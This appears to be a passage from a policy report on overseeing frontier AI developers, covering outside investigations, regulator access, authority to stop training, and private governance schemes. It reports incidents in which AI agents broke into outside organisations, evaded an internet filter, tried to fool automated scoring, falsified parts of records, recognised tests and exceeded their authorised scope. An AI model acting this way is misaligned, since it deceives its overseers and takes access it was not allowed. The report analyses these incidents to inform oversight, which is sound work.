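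The work of Wijk and colleagues shows why outside access is useful. OpenAI reported that the agents were cheating on their test by trying to steal the answers from Hugging Face. Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automated scoring worked so that they could fool it. The two explanations call for different precautions. A developer can prevent theft by guarding the answers better, but an agent that is trying to deceive its examiner may find another way.

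The terms of the visit also show how much control a host keeps. OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could examine, which left out the events in May. The agreement also excluded OpenAI's response to the warnings and its planned fixes, and it let the company remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note it. They took no payment but accepted about $400,000 worth of access to OpenAI's models for their experiments. They admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions. An inspector with a legal right of entry would have less reason to worry about future invitations.

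METR has since called for deeper independent investigations of such incidents, as The Decoder reports in *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Investigators would examine whether particular training runs had taught the agents to misbehave and whether the developer's remedies would work. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

### Voluntary and compulsory access for governments

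Britain's AI Security Institute, which ministers set up without legislation, also depends on developers to give it access voluntarily. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026), a study of six ways to oversee AI, explains that the institute cannot make a developer share a model, change it or hold it back. If a developer refuses to share a model before release, nobody has to tell Parliament or the public. The institute does publish evaluation reports and its testing software, so outsiders can see more of its work than of a developer's private tests.

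CAISI likewise tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. It cannot stop a release, although another part of the US government can, as the order against Anthropic in June showed. No law requires the government to issue such an order after a bad test result.

The European Commission can fine a developer that withholds documents or access to a model, so it does not rely on developers to volunteer them. But if lawyers are right that the AI Act's research exemption covers the escaped agents, a developer could challenge questions like those the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November.

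In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces consumer protection and competition law. In September an official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. The FTC can compel companies to produce documents and testimony, so it can investigate past conduct without their agreement. Its main consumer law prohibits unfair or deceptive practices, which may include false promises about safety. The FTC has no general power to approve models, and to block a release it would need to show that it had legal grounds.

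Illinois's SB 315 will require independent audits of developers from 2028. The missed alarms at OpenAI left records, so an auditor would probably have found them, but perhaps only months later. Regular audits can still prevent the next failure if the auditor reports weak procedures and someone makes the company correct them.

| Body | What it may see | Can it compel access? | Can it stop a release? |
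|---|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Models that developers agree to share | No | No |
| CAISI (US) | Models that developers agree to share | No | No, but other US authorities may |
| European Commission | Documents and models covered by the AI Act | Yes | It can request restriction or withdrawal and fine a refusal |
| FTC (US) | Evidence about possible breaches of the laws it enforces | Yes | Only through legal proceedings |
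| Illinois auditors, from 2028 | Evidence for the audit | State law requires the audit | An audit alone does not stop one |
| Embedded evaluators, as promised | What an employee can see | Only as far as the developer has agreed | No developer has said so |

Voluntary access can be deeper than compulsory access. OpenAI let METR's team see its agents' private reasoning within weeks of the attack, whereas a regulator might have spent those weeks arguing with lawyers about what it was entitled to see. But a developer with something to hide can decline to give access. Governments may need voluntary cooperation for most of their work and a legal right of entry when cooperation ends.

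### Authority to stop

The embedded evaluators in the table are the outside experts whom Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September to place inside their companies. Anthropic promised them permanent, employee-level access, a large improvement on a six-day visit. Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Say No?*, welcome the idea but argue that checking a decision is being confused with having the authority to stop it. In October they could find no laboratory that had described who outside the company could stop anything.

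Anthropic offered bank supervision as a model. Rosenbacke and colleagues reply that the plan leaves out three features of that supervision. Banks cannot cut off their supervisors' pay. Supervisors can escalate a concern in known steps, from a question to a warning to an order. They can also act if those steps fail, for instance by freezing a product or withdrawing the bank's licence. Most supervision consists of questions and letters, but banks take the letters seriously because they know stronger action may follow.

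One proposal is to pay evaluators from a common fund and give a person outside the company's chain of command the power to halt three actions: starting a training run above a certain size, releasing a model above a certain level of capability, and letting agents operate outside their test environment. A contract between the developer and an independent body could create this power, and a law could later make it permanent. The proposal cites the New York clearing house as a precedent. Before the United States had a central bank, the clearing house inspected its member banks and suspended those that failed.

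A supervisor with the authority to stop an activity can do little good unless someone detects and discloses problems. If OpenAI had had such a supervisor, the agents' unauthorised internet access in May would have been grounds to halt the work. But someone would have had to report it to the supervisor, and OpenAI's staff did not get the message even to their own leaders.

Regulators can also leave a power unused. Rosenbacke and colleagues note that Switzerland's financial regulator worried about Credit Suisse for years and used many of its powers, but never the strongest, before the bank collapsed in 2023. They therefore want to know whether anyone has ever used or tested a power to stop.

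A contract has further weaknesses. The developer helps write it and could set the thresholds so high that they are never reached. A supervisor created by contract would have no public mandate, which is a problem if it delays a useful medical system on weak evidence and nobody can appeal. Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that the arrangement would eventually need a law.

### When the overseer cannot evaluate the system

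Even a supervisor with every legal power has to judge when to use those powers. Some theorists doubt that people will be able to judge systems much more capable than themselves. If they are right, more inspectors and stronger laws might not be enough.

Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough parity of understanding between those who govern and those they govern. The paper tests the assumption with a thought experiment in which an AI far more capable than any human institution receives limited authority to govern. It asks whether the arrangement could meet six conditions:

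- people can follow the reasons for its decisions;
- it answers for its conduct and faces consequences;
- people can correct it or shut it down;
- people can contest decisions that affect them;
- it stays within its assigned task;
- it does not collapse when one part fails.

The arrangement fails four of the six conditions. Rost thinks better institutions might keep the system to its task and make the arrangement robust. The other two, giving reasons people can follow and letting them contest decisions, would require new political theory. The conditions also tend to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the system.

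In this thought experiment, the AI is the ruler. A regulator inspecting a developer's model is in a different position because it can refuse permission without having to live under the model's decisions. The same author's study of six oversight arrangements is closer to the regulator's problem because it examines how people oversee an AI.

That study applies the same conditions to computer-aided criminal sentencing, American regulation of AI medical devices, the EU AI Act, nuclear inspections, the UK institute and developers' voluntary commitments. Rost rates each arrangement on each condition as strong, adequate, strained or failing. Nuclear inspections serve only as an analogy. The other five are in order of how far the AI's abilities exceed its overseers'. Rost rates three conditions as strained or failing for sentencing, one for medical devices, three for the EU AI Act, four for the UK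 institute and six for voluntary commitments.

The paper also distinguishes between the reasons an overseer cannot see what it needs to. A company may keep a simple formula secret, as with some sentencing software, and a court or legislature can solve that by ordering disclosure. Disclosure helps much less if the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. Rost cites research in which frontier models recognised evaluations with nearly 80 per cent accuracy. Disclosure also doesn't help much if the developer writes the standard, runs the test and interprets the result, because there is no independent overseer to receive the information.

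The ratings are weak evidence that a gap in ability causes oversight to fail. One person designed the conditions and assigned the ratings. Even so, the sequence is uneven, and if voluntary commitments are excluded, it is only three, one, three and four. The arrangements at the top of the scale are also the newest and have the least legal authority. Rost acknowledges that the study cannot separate these explanations and offers the pattern as a hypothesis for other researchers to test.

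The two OpenAI incidents do not strongly support the argument either. OpenAI's staff understood what the agents were doing on 27 June, and Kwon described the Medicare breach as "not super-sophisticated". Most of the delay came from more ordinary failures, such as an alarm that nobody escalated and an email sent to the wrong inbox. The outside investigation supports the argument more. Wijk and colleagues had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered often unreliable. They also found that agents had falsified parts of about 7 per cent of the records examined, though always on a small scale. Monitors who rely on such records, or on AI to read them, may miss things without knowing it.

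### Banks and drugs

Regulators already oversee products they could not make. A drug regulator does not need to know how to invent a medicine, because it requires the manufacturer to run trials and show that the medicine works. Bank supervisors can see that a bank has too little capital without being good traders. On this view, the state can leave the expertise with AI developers and require them to provide the proof.

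Rost's ratings partly support this reply. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) does best of the six, with only one condition under strain, and it has authorised more than 1,250 AI medical devices. It can order a recall without understanding every detail of a device. The power to shut something down depends more on law than on matching its abilities. But the FDA's success so far does not show that it could judge a frontier model, because most of these devices perform narrow tasks and it had not authorised any that used generative AI, which produces text or images.

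The comparison with drugs is weakest on testing, because a model, unlike a medicine, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better. A test can show that a model is able to do something dangerous. If the test doesn't find that ability, the model may have concealed it, or the examiner may have asked in the wrong way. Drug trials can also miss rare side effects, so regulators keep monitoring medicines after approval and withdraw those that turn out to be harmful. The same approach works for a model that runs on the developer's servers, but not once people have downloaded its weights.

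Banks hide things from their supervisors, but a supervisor can check a bank's books against the records of its borrowers and other banks. For an AI developer's internal tests, the only complete records are usually the developer's own. Hugging Face's records provided an independent check in July because the agents had attacked the company and it noticed. If the agents had stayed inside OpenAI's network, there would have been no outside records to compare.

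Both comparisons also depend on the regulator having enough time. A medicine stays the same for years after approval, whereas developers replace their leading models within months. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest publishing how long each model takes to build and how long independent experts take to check it. They warn that these figures would not measure safety, because the length of a review does not determine its quality. A widening gap between the two times would at least show that checking was falling behind.

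Drug regulation offers another idea for the stage at which both OpenAI incidents happened. In the United States, a company needs the FDA's permission to test a new drug on people, long before the drug goes on sale. Under an equivalent rule for AI, a developer would need permission to run powerful agents in any environment from which they might reach other people's computers. The regulator could ask how the developer would contain the agents, who would watch them and who could end the test, without having to understand the model as well as its developer does.

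## Whether companies and private bodies can govern in the state's place

A permit system for testing powerful agents would need a law, an agency and probably several years of preparation. But a developer can tighten its own tests overnight, and two private organisations were reading OpenAI's records within weeks of the Hugging Face attack. Some scholars and companies therefore want private bodies to do more of the governing. All their designs leave the state some role, though its size varies.

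### Private regulators with a public licence

Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, proposes a market in which private regulators compete to oversee developers. It would work as follows:

1. A legislature sets up a commission, which licenses private regulators that have the necessary skills and are independent of the industry.
2. Each regulator publishes its own safety and security standards. A developer can choose a regulator or do without one.
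3. The regulator audits the developer every year and certifies it if it meets the standards.
4. A certified developer gains protection from tort claims, or lawsuits for compensation, over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
5. The developer loses this protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the regulator withdraws its certificate.
6. The commission regularly audits the regulators too, and can revoke the licence of one that ignores violations.

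Suppose a criminal uses a certified model to defraud pensioners. Today the victims could sue the developer for negligence, and a jury might decide whether its safeguards were reasonable. Under Ball's plan, they could normally sue only the criminal. If the developer's own agent escaped from a test and committed the fraud, the victims could still sue the developer, because the plan protects developers only from claims over misuse by others. The plan would therefore not have protected OpenAI from a claim by Hugging Face.

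Ball compares AI with the telephone network. Fraud victims can't sue a phone company just because the fraudster used its lines, and AI will have at least as many uses as the telephone. Lawsuits also tend to target whoever has the most money. Ball gives the example of Manus, an agent that a Chinese start-up built on models from Alibaba and Anthropic. If Manus harmed someone, Anthropic would be the easiest company to sue, however small its part in the harm. Ball adds that only about half the money awarded in American tort cases reaches the victims, compared with an estimated 85 per cent under the federal programme for vaccine injuries.

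The vaccine programme fits Ball's plan poorly, because it pays victims and his plan has no compensation fund. Public agencies also regulate phone companies extensively, as he acknowledges, whereas a certified developer would answer mainly to a regulator it had chosen.

Developers might choose the most lenient regulator. Ball's safeguard is that when a regulator loses its licence, every developer it certified loses protection, including those that did nothing wrong. Suppose a lenient regulator saves a developer $20 million a year and losing protection would cost $500 million. The developer would still save money on average by choosing the lenient regulator if the yearly chance of revocation were below 4 per cent. The commission might also hesitate to revoke a licence if most leading developors had the same regulator, since revoking it over one company's accident would expose them all to lawsuits.

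In *On Private Governance*, an essay in his newsletter Hyperdimensional, Ball explains why he would rather not have officials write the standards. Nobody yet knows how to measure the safety of an AI system, so the rules will need frequent revision. A government should change its rules slowly because it can imprison people, whereas a private body has no such power and can experiment more freely. This argument is persuasive for choosing between testing methods, but weaker where the aim is already clear, since nobody needs to experiment to decide that an agent should not break into a hospital.

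Ball's plan needs a legislature to grant the protection and a commission to supervise the regulators. It also needs courts that might otherwise hold developers liable. If courts rarely did so for misuse, the protection would be worth little and few developers would join. On Börzel's scale this is delegation, but developers would join to gain relief from existing law rather than to avoid the threat of a new one.

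### Standards without a licence

Mueller and Yoo (2025), in *Taking Standards Seriously*, would rely instead on voluntary standards that companies, academics and civil society groups write together in standards organisations. They argue that private standards draw on better expertise, adapt faster and cross borders more easily than government regulation does in practice, though they do not claim that private standards are ideal. On expertise, they note that new AI PhDs can earn as much as $800,000 a year in industry, which few agencies could match.

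Competition can also reveal which standard is best. Many people once expected Bluetooth to connect computers to local networks, but Wi-Fi won because it had better range and speed. Standards organisations compete too. In the 1990s Tim Berners-Lee, the web's inventor, grew frustrated with how slowly the Internet Engineering Task Force worked and helped found the World Wide Web Consortium.

These examples make the case for safety standards look stronger than it is. A laptop maker that ignores Wi-Fi loses customers because its machines won't connect, but a developer that skips an expensive safety test may have a product that works just as well for its buyers. Mueller and Yoo recognise the problem and cite standards against algorithmic bias as an example of rules that cost money without an immediate return.

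Mueller and Yoo expect several pressures to make companies comply with voluntary standards. Governments might regulate if the standards fail. Courts might treat compliance as evidence of reasonable care, and the Federal Trade Commission can act against a company that falsely claims to follow a standard. Companies that left an open standards process for a more lenient one might also face a public backlash. All of these pressures except the backlash depend on a state, and Mueller and Yoo expect even the backlash to work partly by provoking regulation.

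They treat the second Trump administration's hostility to regulatory agencies as a reason to use private standards, because private standards cost the government less. But that hostility also makes the threat of regulation less credible, and they call this threat one of the most powerful forces against weak standards.

AI companies asked governments for common standards at the G7 summit in Evian in June 2026. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested a US-led standards body that would work closely with other democracies, according to Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged governments not to adopt rules that differ from country to country. A common standard would save the companies money, but Sam Altman of OpenAI also warned G7 leaders not to cede their responsibilities to companies like his.

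The Brookings commentary recommends accepting the offer, provided that governments and civil society take part and someone enforces the result. Companies already cooperate on technical matters, such as how models connect to other software and how agents communicate. The commentary also wants standards for the companies' behaviour, including whether they give competitors access to computing power. It cites the Financial Action Task Force, which blacklists countries that do too little about money laundering, and the Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, whose capital rules national regulators enforce. It wrongly says the Basel Committee was founded after the 2008 crisis. Central banks founded the committee in 1974, and the Basel III rules followed the crisis.

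Both bodies support the case for enforcement, but neither is private. Their members are mostly governments, central banks and bank supervisors. In an AI body on the same model, states would cooperate and companies would advise them, and national regulators would be needed to apply the body's rules. The United States has no such regulator for frontier AI.

### Buyers, insurers and employers

*Looking Beyond the Government's Regulatory Toolkit* (Cibralic, Predd and Girven, 2026), a study from the American research organisation RAND, examines what groups outside government could do under existing law. It draws on published research, interviews and five tabletop exercises, in which participants play out a scenario. It recommends that developers set up separate risk teams, write down the case for each system's safety and give staff a formal way to raise alarms. Large customers, investors and insurers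 could demand good risk management before they buy, invest or provide cover. Employers, unions and charities could help workers retrain and make communities more resilient to AI-related shocks.

A formal way to raise alarms might have helped OpenAI before the Hugging Face attack. However, interviews and exercises can show which measures people consider feasible, but not whether companies will pay for them. Insurers also depend on the law, because developers buy liability cover in case someone sues them. Ball's protection from lawsuits would therefore reduce insurers' influence over misuse.

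*Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, another RAND study (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026), found that comprehensive federal measures seemed unlikely within five to ten years. It suggests concentrating on approaches that do not need the federal government, which still leaves a role for state legislatures and the courts.

### What California enacted

California considered a bill, SB 813, that was close to Ball's plan. Its source was Fathom, according to the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026). Ball was a fellow at Fathom, a non-profit. The March 2025 version would have given developers immunity from civil claims over models that a private regulator had certified, as the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813* (2025) explains. Legislators later replaced the immunity with a presumption that a certified developer had taken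 reasonable care, which victims could try to disprove, and then removed the presumption too.

A California law passed in September 2026, reproduced in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gives the state's Government Operations Agency until 1 January 2028 to write criteria for "independent verification organizations", which are auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. The agency can suspend or remove them. The auditors may charge the companies they assess if the fee does not depend on the result. Developers do not have to use one. In a lawsuit, an audit that follows the agency's standards is relevant evidence but does not settle the case.

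A companion law, AB 1405, regulates AI auditors more widely. From 2029, only registered auditors may check a company's internal controls for compliance with state law, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). They may not audit their own work or assign anyone who, in the previous year, held a responsible job at the company in the area being audited. An auditor who breaks the rules can lose registration and be referred to the attorney general. The auditor gives the report to the company, and the law does not require it to be published. An earlier draft barred auditors from taking a job with the company for a year after the audit, but the final law only bars them from seeking or accepting one during the audit.

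California has therefore adopted Ball's idea of publicly approved private assessors without the reward meant to attract developers. Victims keep their right to sue, but developers have less reason to volunteer. Some may still want an audit as evidence in court, or because customers ask for one. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from Sen. Jerry McNerney's office, calls SB 813 a "voluntary flexible framework" and quotes McNerney, the bill's author, as saying that Washington is "unable or unwilling" to assess AI's risks. California will not know for at least a year whether developers want such audits.

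### Anthropic's dropped pledge

Companies' own conduct is a more direct test of private governance. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets the company's danger thresholds, once included a promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported in February 2026, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped the promise. Under the new policy, it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

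The simplest explanation for why Anthropic dropped its promise to pause is that it faced competition and no credible threat of law. It would have lost customers and investment by pausing alone, and the federal government was trying to remove state AI laws. The company could also reasonably have judged that a lone pause would let a less careful developer take the lead. To tell these motives apart, researchers could see whether Anthropic restores the promise if its rivals accept the same one. A company worried only about falling behind should be willing to do so.

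California law may have played a part too, though there is no public evidence that it influenced Anthropic. Since January 2026, SB 53 has penalised large developers that break their own published safety frameworks, so breaking a promise first made in 2023 could now lead to a fine. If other developers also removed their firmest commitments after January, that would suggest that making promises enforceable leads companies to promise less.

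### Pauses and a shelved release

Six months later, Anthropic paused some of its work anyway. In July it disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during badly configured tests. Its post of 31 August, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, reported that it had halted external cybersecurity evaluations and, for several weeks, stopped training models in its riskier reinforcement learning environments, where models learn from rewards for successful actions. Anthropic evidently did not need a written promise to pause. But the pause was a response to incidents and covered only part of the company's work, whereas the old pledge was meant to prevent harm.

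OpenAI took similar steps after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026, Axios reported in *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* that the company had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models intended for release. OpenAI kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August and began releasing GPT-6 Astra six days later.

Liability could explain both companies' pauses. The agents were working for the developers, so neither company could blame a customer, and a second break-in after a known failure would look worse in court. The companies may just as plausibly have paused on their own judgement, because engineers needed to learn how the agents had got out before running them again. Before the attack, OpenAI had resumed testing within days of shutting down the software store that agents had taken over. It paused training only after it learned that its agents had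 attacked another company. Public exposure may have prompted the pause, or the leaders may have understood the danger only then.

A better comparison would be a serious incident that OpenAI discovered before any outsider did. If the company paused just as readily, fear of publicity and lawsuits would be a weaker explanation. Minutes of the meetings where leaders decided to pause would also help. The Federal Trade Commission and people who sue can demand such records, although the public may never see them.

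In September OpenAI announced a broader pause, covering most other training, testing and use of its most capable models with tools. News agencies disagree about the cause. The Press Trust of India, in *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*, reported that on 20 September an agent in training had evaded an internet filter and questioned an outside chatbot. The Associated Press connected the pause with incidents over the summer in which agents had probed US government websites. If the chatbot incident was the trigger, OpenAI's own judgement is the better explanation, because hardly anyone would sue over a question to a chatbot. OpenAI had reason to fear an official response, however, if the trigger was the probing of government websites.

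Later that month Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* that OpenAI had dropped plans to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope. OpenAI was most likely concerned about losing customers, since few businesses would want an agent that might alter files without permission. Releasing a product with a known defect would also invite lawsuits. OpenAI's judgement about safety would be easier to distinguish from its commercial interests if it held back a model that customers wanted and that endangered only third parties.

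These cases count against the narrowest version of the shadow of hierarchy, in which developers restrain themselves only when their home government is about to legislate, since Trump opposed new AI rules throughout. But the companies still faced possible lawsuits, state investigations and, from August, European fines. They could also expect a different president one day, so their restraint is weak evidence about how they would behave without any state.

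### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* describes four layers of safety checks. Companies should monitor their models, during training and use, for dangerous abilities and for attempts to hack or enter systems in unintended ways. An internal team and an independent outside auditor or evaluator should each check that this monitoring works. An independent committee of the company's board should receive everyone's reports and see that problems are fixed.

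OpenAI already had monitoring tools and a board committee on safety when its agents attacked Hugging Face, so the main thing the accord adds for OpenAI is a regular outside auditor. Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not provide for a common auditor or a common way of testing. Each company can choose and pay its own auditor and keep the findings private.

The accord has no legal force, and a company that ignores it faces no penalty under it, though the Federal Trade Commission could act if the company falsely claimed to comply. Trump called the accord morally binding and told reporters that AI companies should police themselves. According to The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026), the accord states that it "may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

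On 3 December administration officials met the companies to agree on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December the companies are to set up their internal teams, hire outside auditors and announce how they will put the controls in place. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards, and will "aim" to have a board committee meet to review compliance. After two months, the visible result was a timetable. Outsiders will know whether a company has hired an auditor only if the company tells them, and the auditor may still see very little.

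The companies had several reasons to sign the accord. It commits them to little they were not already doing or considering, and it might reduce demands for a law. Refusing the president could also have been risky, as Anthropic had learned when it refused the Pentagon. If that risk influenced the companies, they were responding to state power even without a threat of legislation. A useful test will be whether they keep the accord's more expensive promises after officials stop calling meetings.

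The administration also promised a federal review of AI's risks and opportunities. In October Trump announced an interagency Super Intelligence Force, due to report within 120 days, around the start of February 2027, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). Its report could lead to legislation, but Trump has described its purpose as keeping America ahead.

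Government involvement does not guarantee openness either. Officials finished the framework for voluntary federal testing of new models by August but would not say whether they would publish it, as Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported.

### Expertise, capture and free riding

Private bodies were faster than public ones in 2026. OpenAI could stop a training run the same day, while California's register of auditors will open more than two years after the governor signed the law. Companies also know their own systems best, but neither speed nor knowledge guarantees that they will act in the public's interest.

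Regulatory capture, in which a regulator comes to serve the industry it oversees, can happen without bribery. A regulator may rely on companies for information or hire their former employees, and its staff may hope to work for them later. Mueller and Yoo warn that large companies can use their technical knowledge in standards organisations to steer the rules towards their own interests or raise costs for smaller rivals. Charities often lack the money and time to attend meetings, even when these are open to all.

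Private regulators have a conflict of interest because the companies they judge usually pay them. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks paid the agencies that rated their mortgage securities and could take their business to a more generous agency. California's ban on fees that depend on the result helps, but an auditor that earns half its income from one developer will still hesitate to fail that developer. The state agency could limit this dependence when it writes its criteria. Ball suggests requiring private regulators' staff to sell their shares in AI companies and limiting how many of them come from the industry.

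Public agencies can also fall under the influence of an industry or a politician. Several competing private regulators might be harder to capture than one agency, particularly if a president could use the agency to punish critics. But competition helps only if developers gain by choosing a strict regulator. If customers and courts cannot tell a strict certificate from a lenient one, developers will probably buy the cheaper one.

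Free riding limits any voluntary arrangement. A developer outside the accord can benefit from public trust in AI without paying for auditors, and an accident at that company could damage that trust despite the signatories' audits. All six signatories are American, and none can require DeepSeek or Mistral to join. Ball notes that even sharing safety information may break competition law, which is one reason he wants an intermediary.

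Private bodies also lack a public mandate. Under the accord, the companies will meet regularly to write safety standards, but the accord reserves no seat for the hospitals, workers or foreign governments that the companies' agents might affect. This falls short of the open process that Mueller and Yoo consider necessary for legitimacy.

| Task | What private bodies have done | Where they relied on a state |
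|---|---|---|
| Goal setting | Developers set danger thresholds and limits on use for their own models | The president convened the accord; no private body has set priorities that bind all developers |
| Coherence | Companies agreed on some technical standards, and leading developers adopted similar safety frameworks | California and New York made such frameworks compulsory; an international standards body would need governments to enforce its rules |
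| Steering | OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training, and OpenAI shelved a model | Possible lawsuits and investigations may have influenced them; stopping a rival would need public authority |
| Monitoring | Hugging Face detected an attack, OpenAI searched its old records, and METR and Redwood Research examined OpenAI's agents | Outside researchers had no legal right of entry; compulsory audits and demands for records depend on law |
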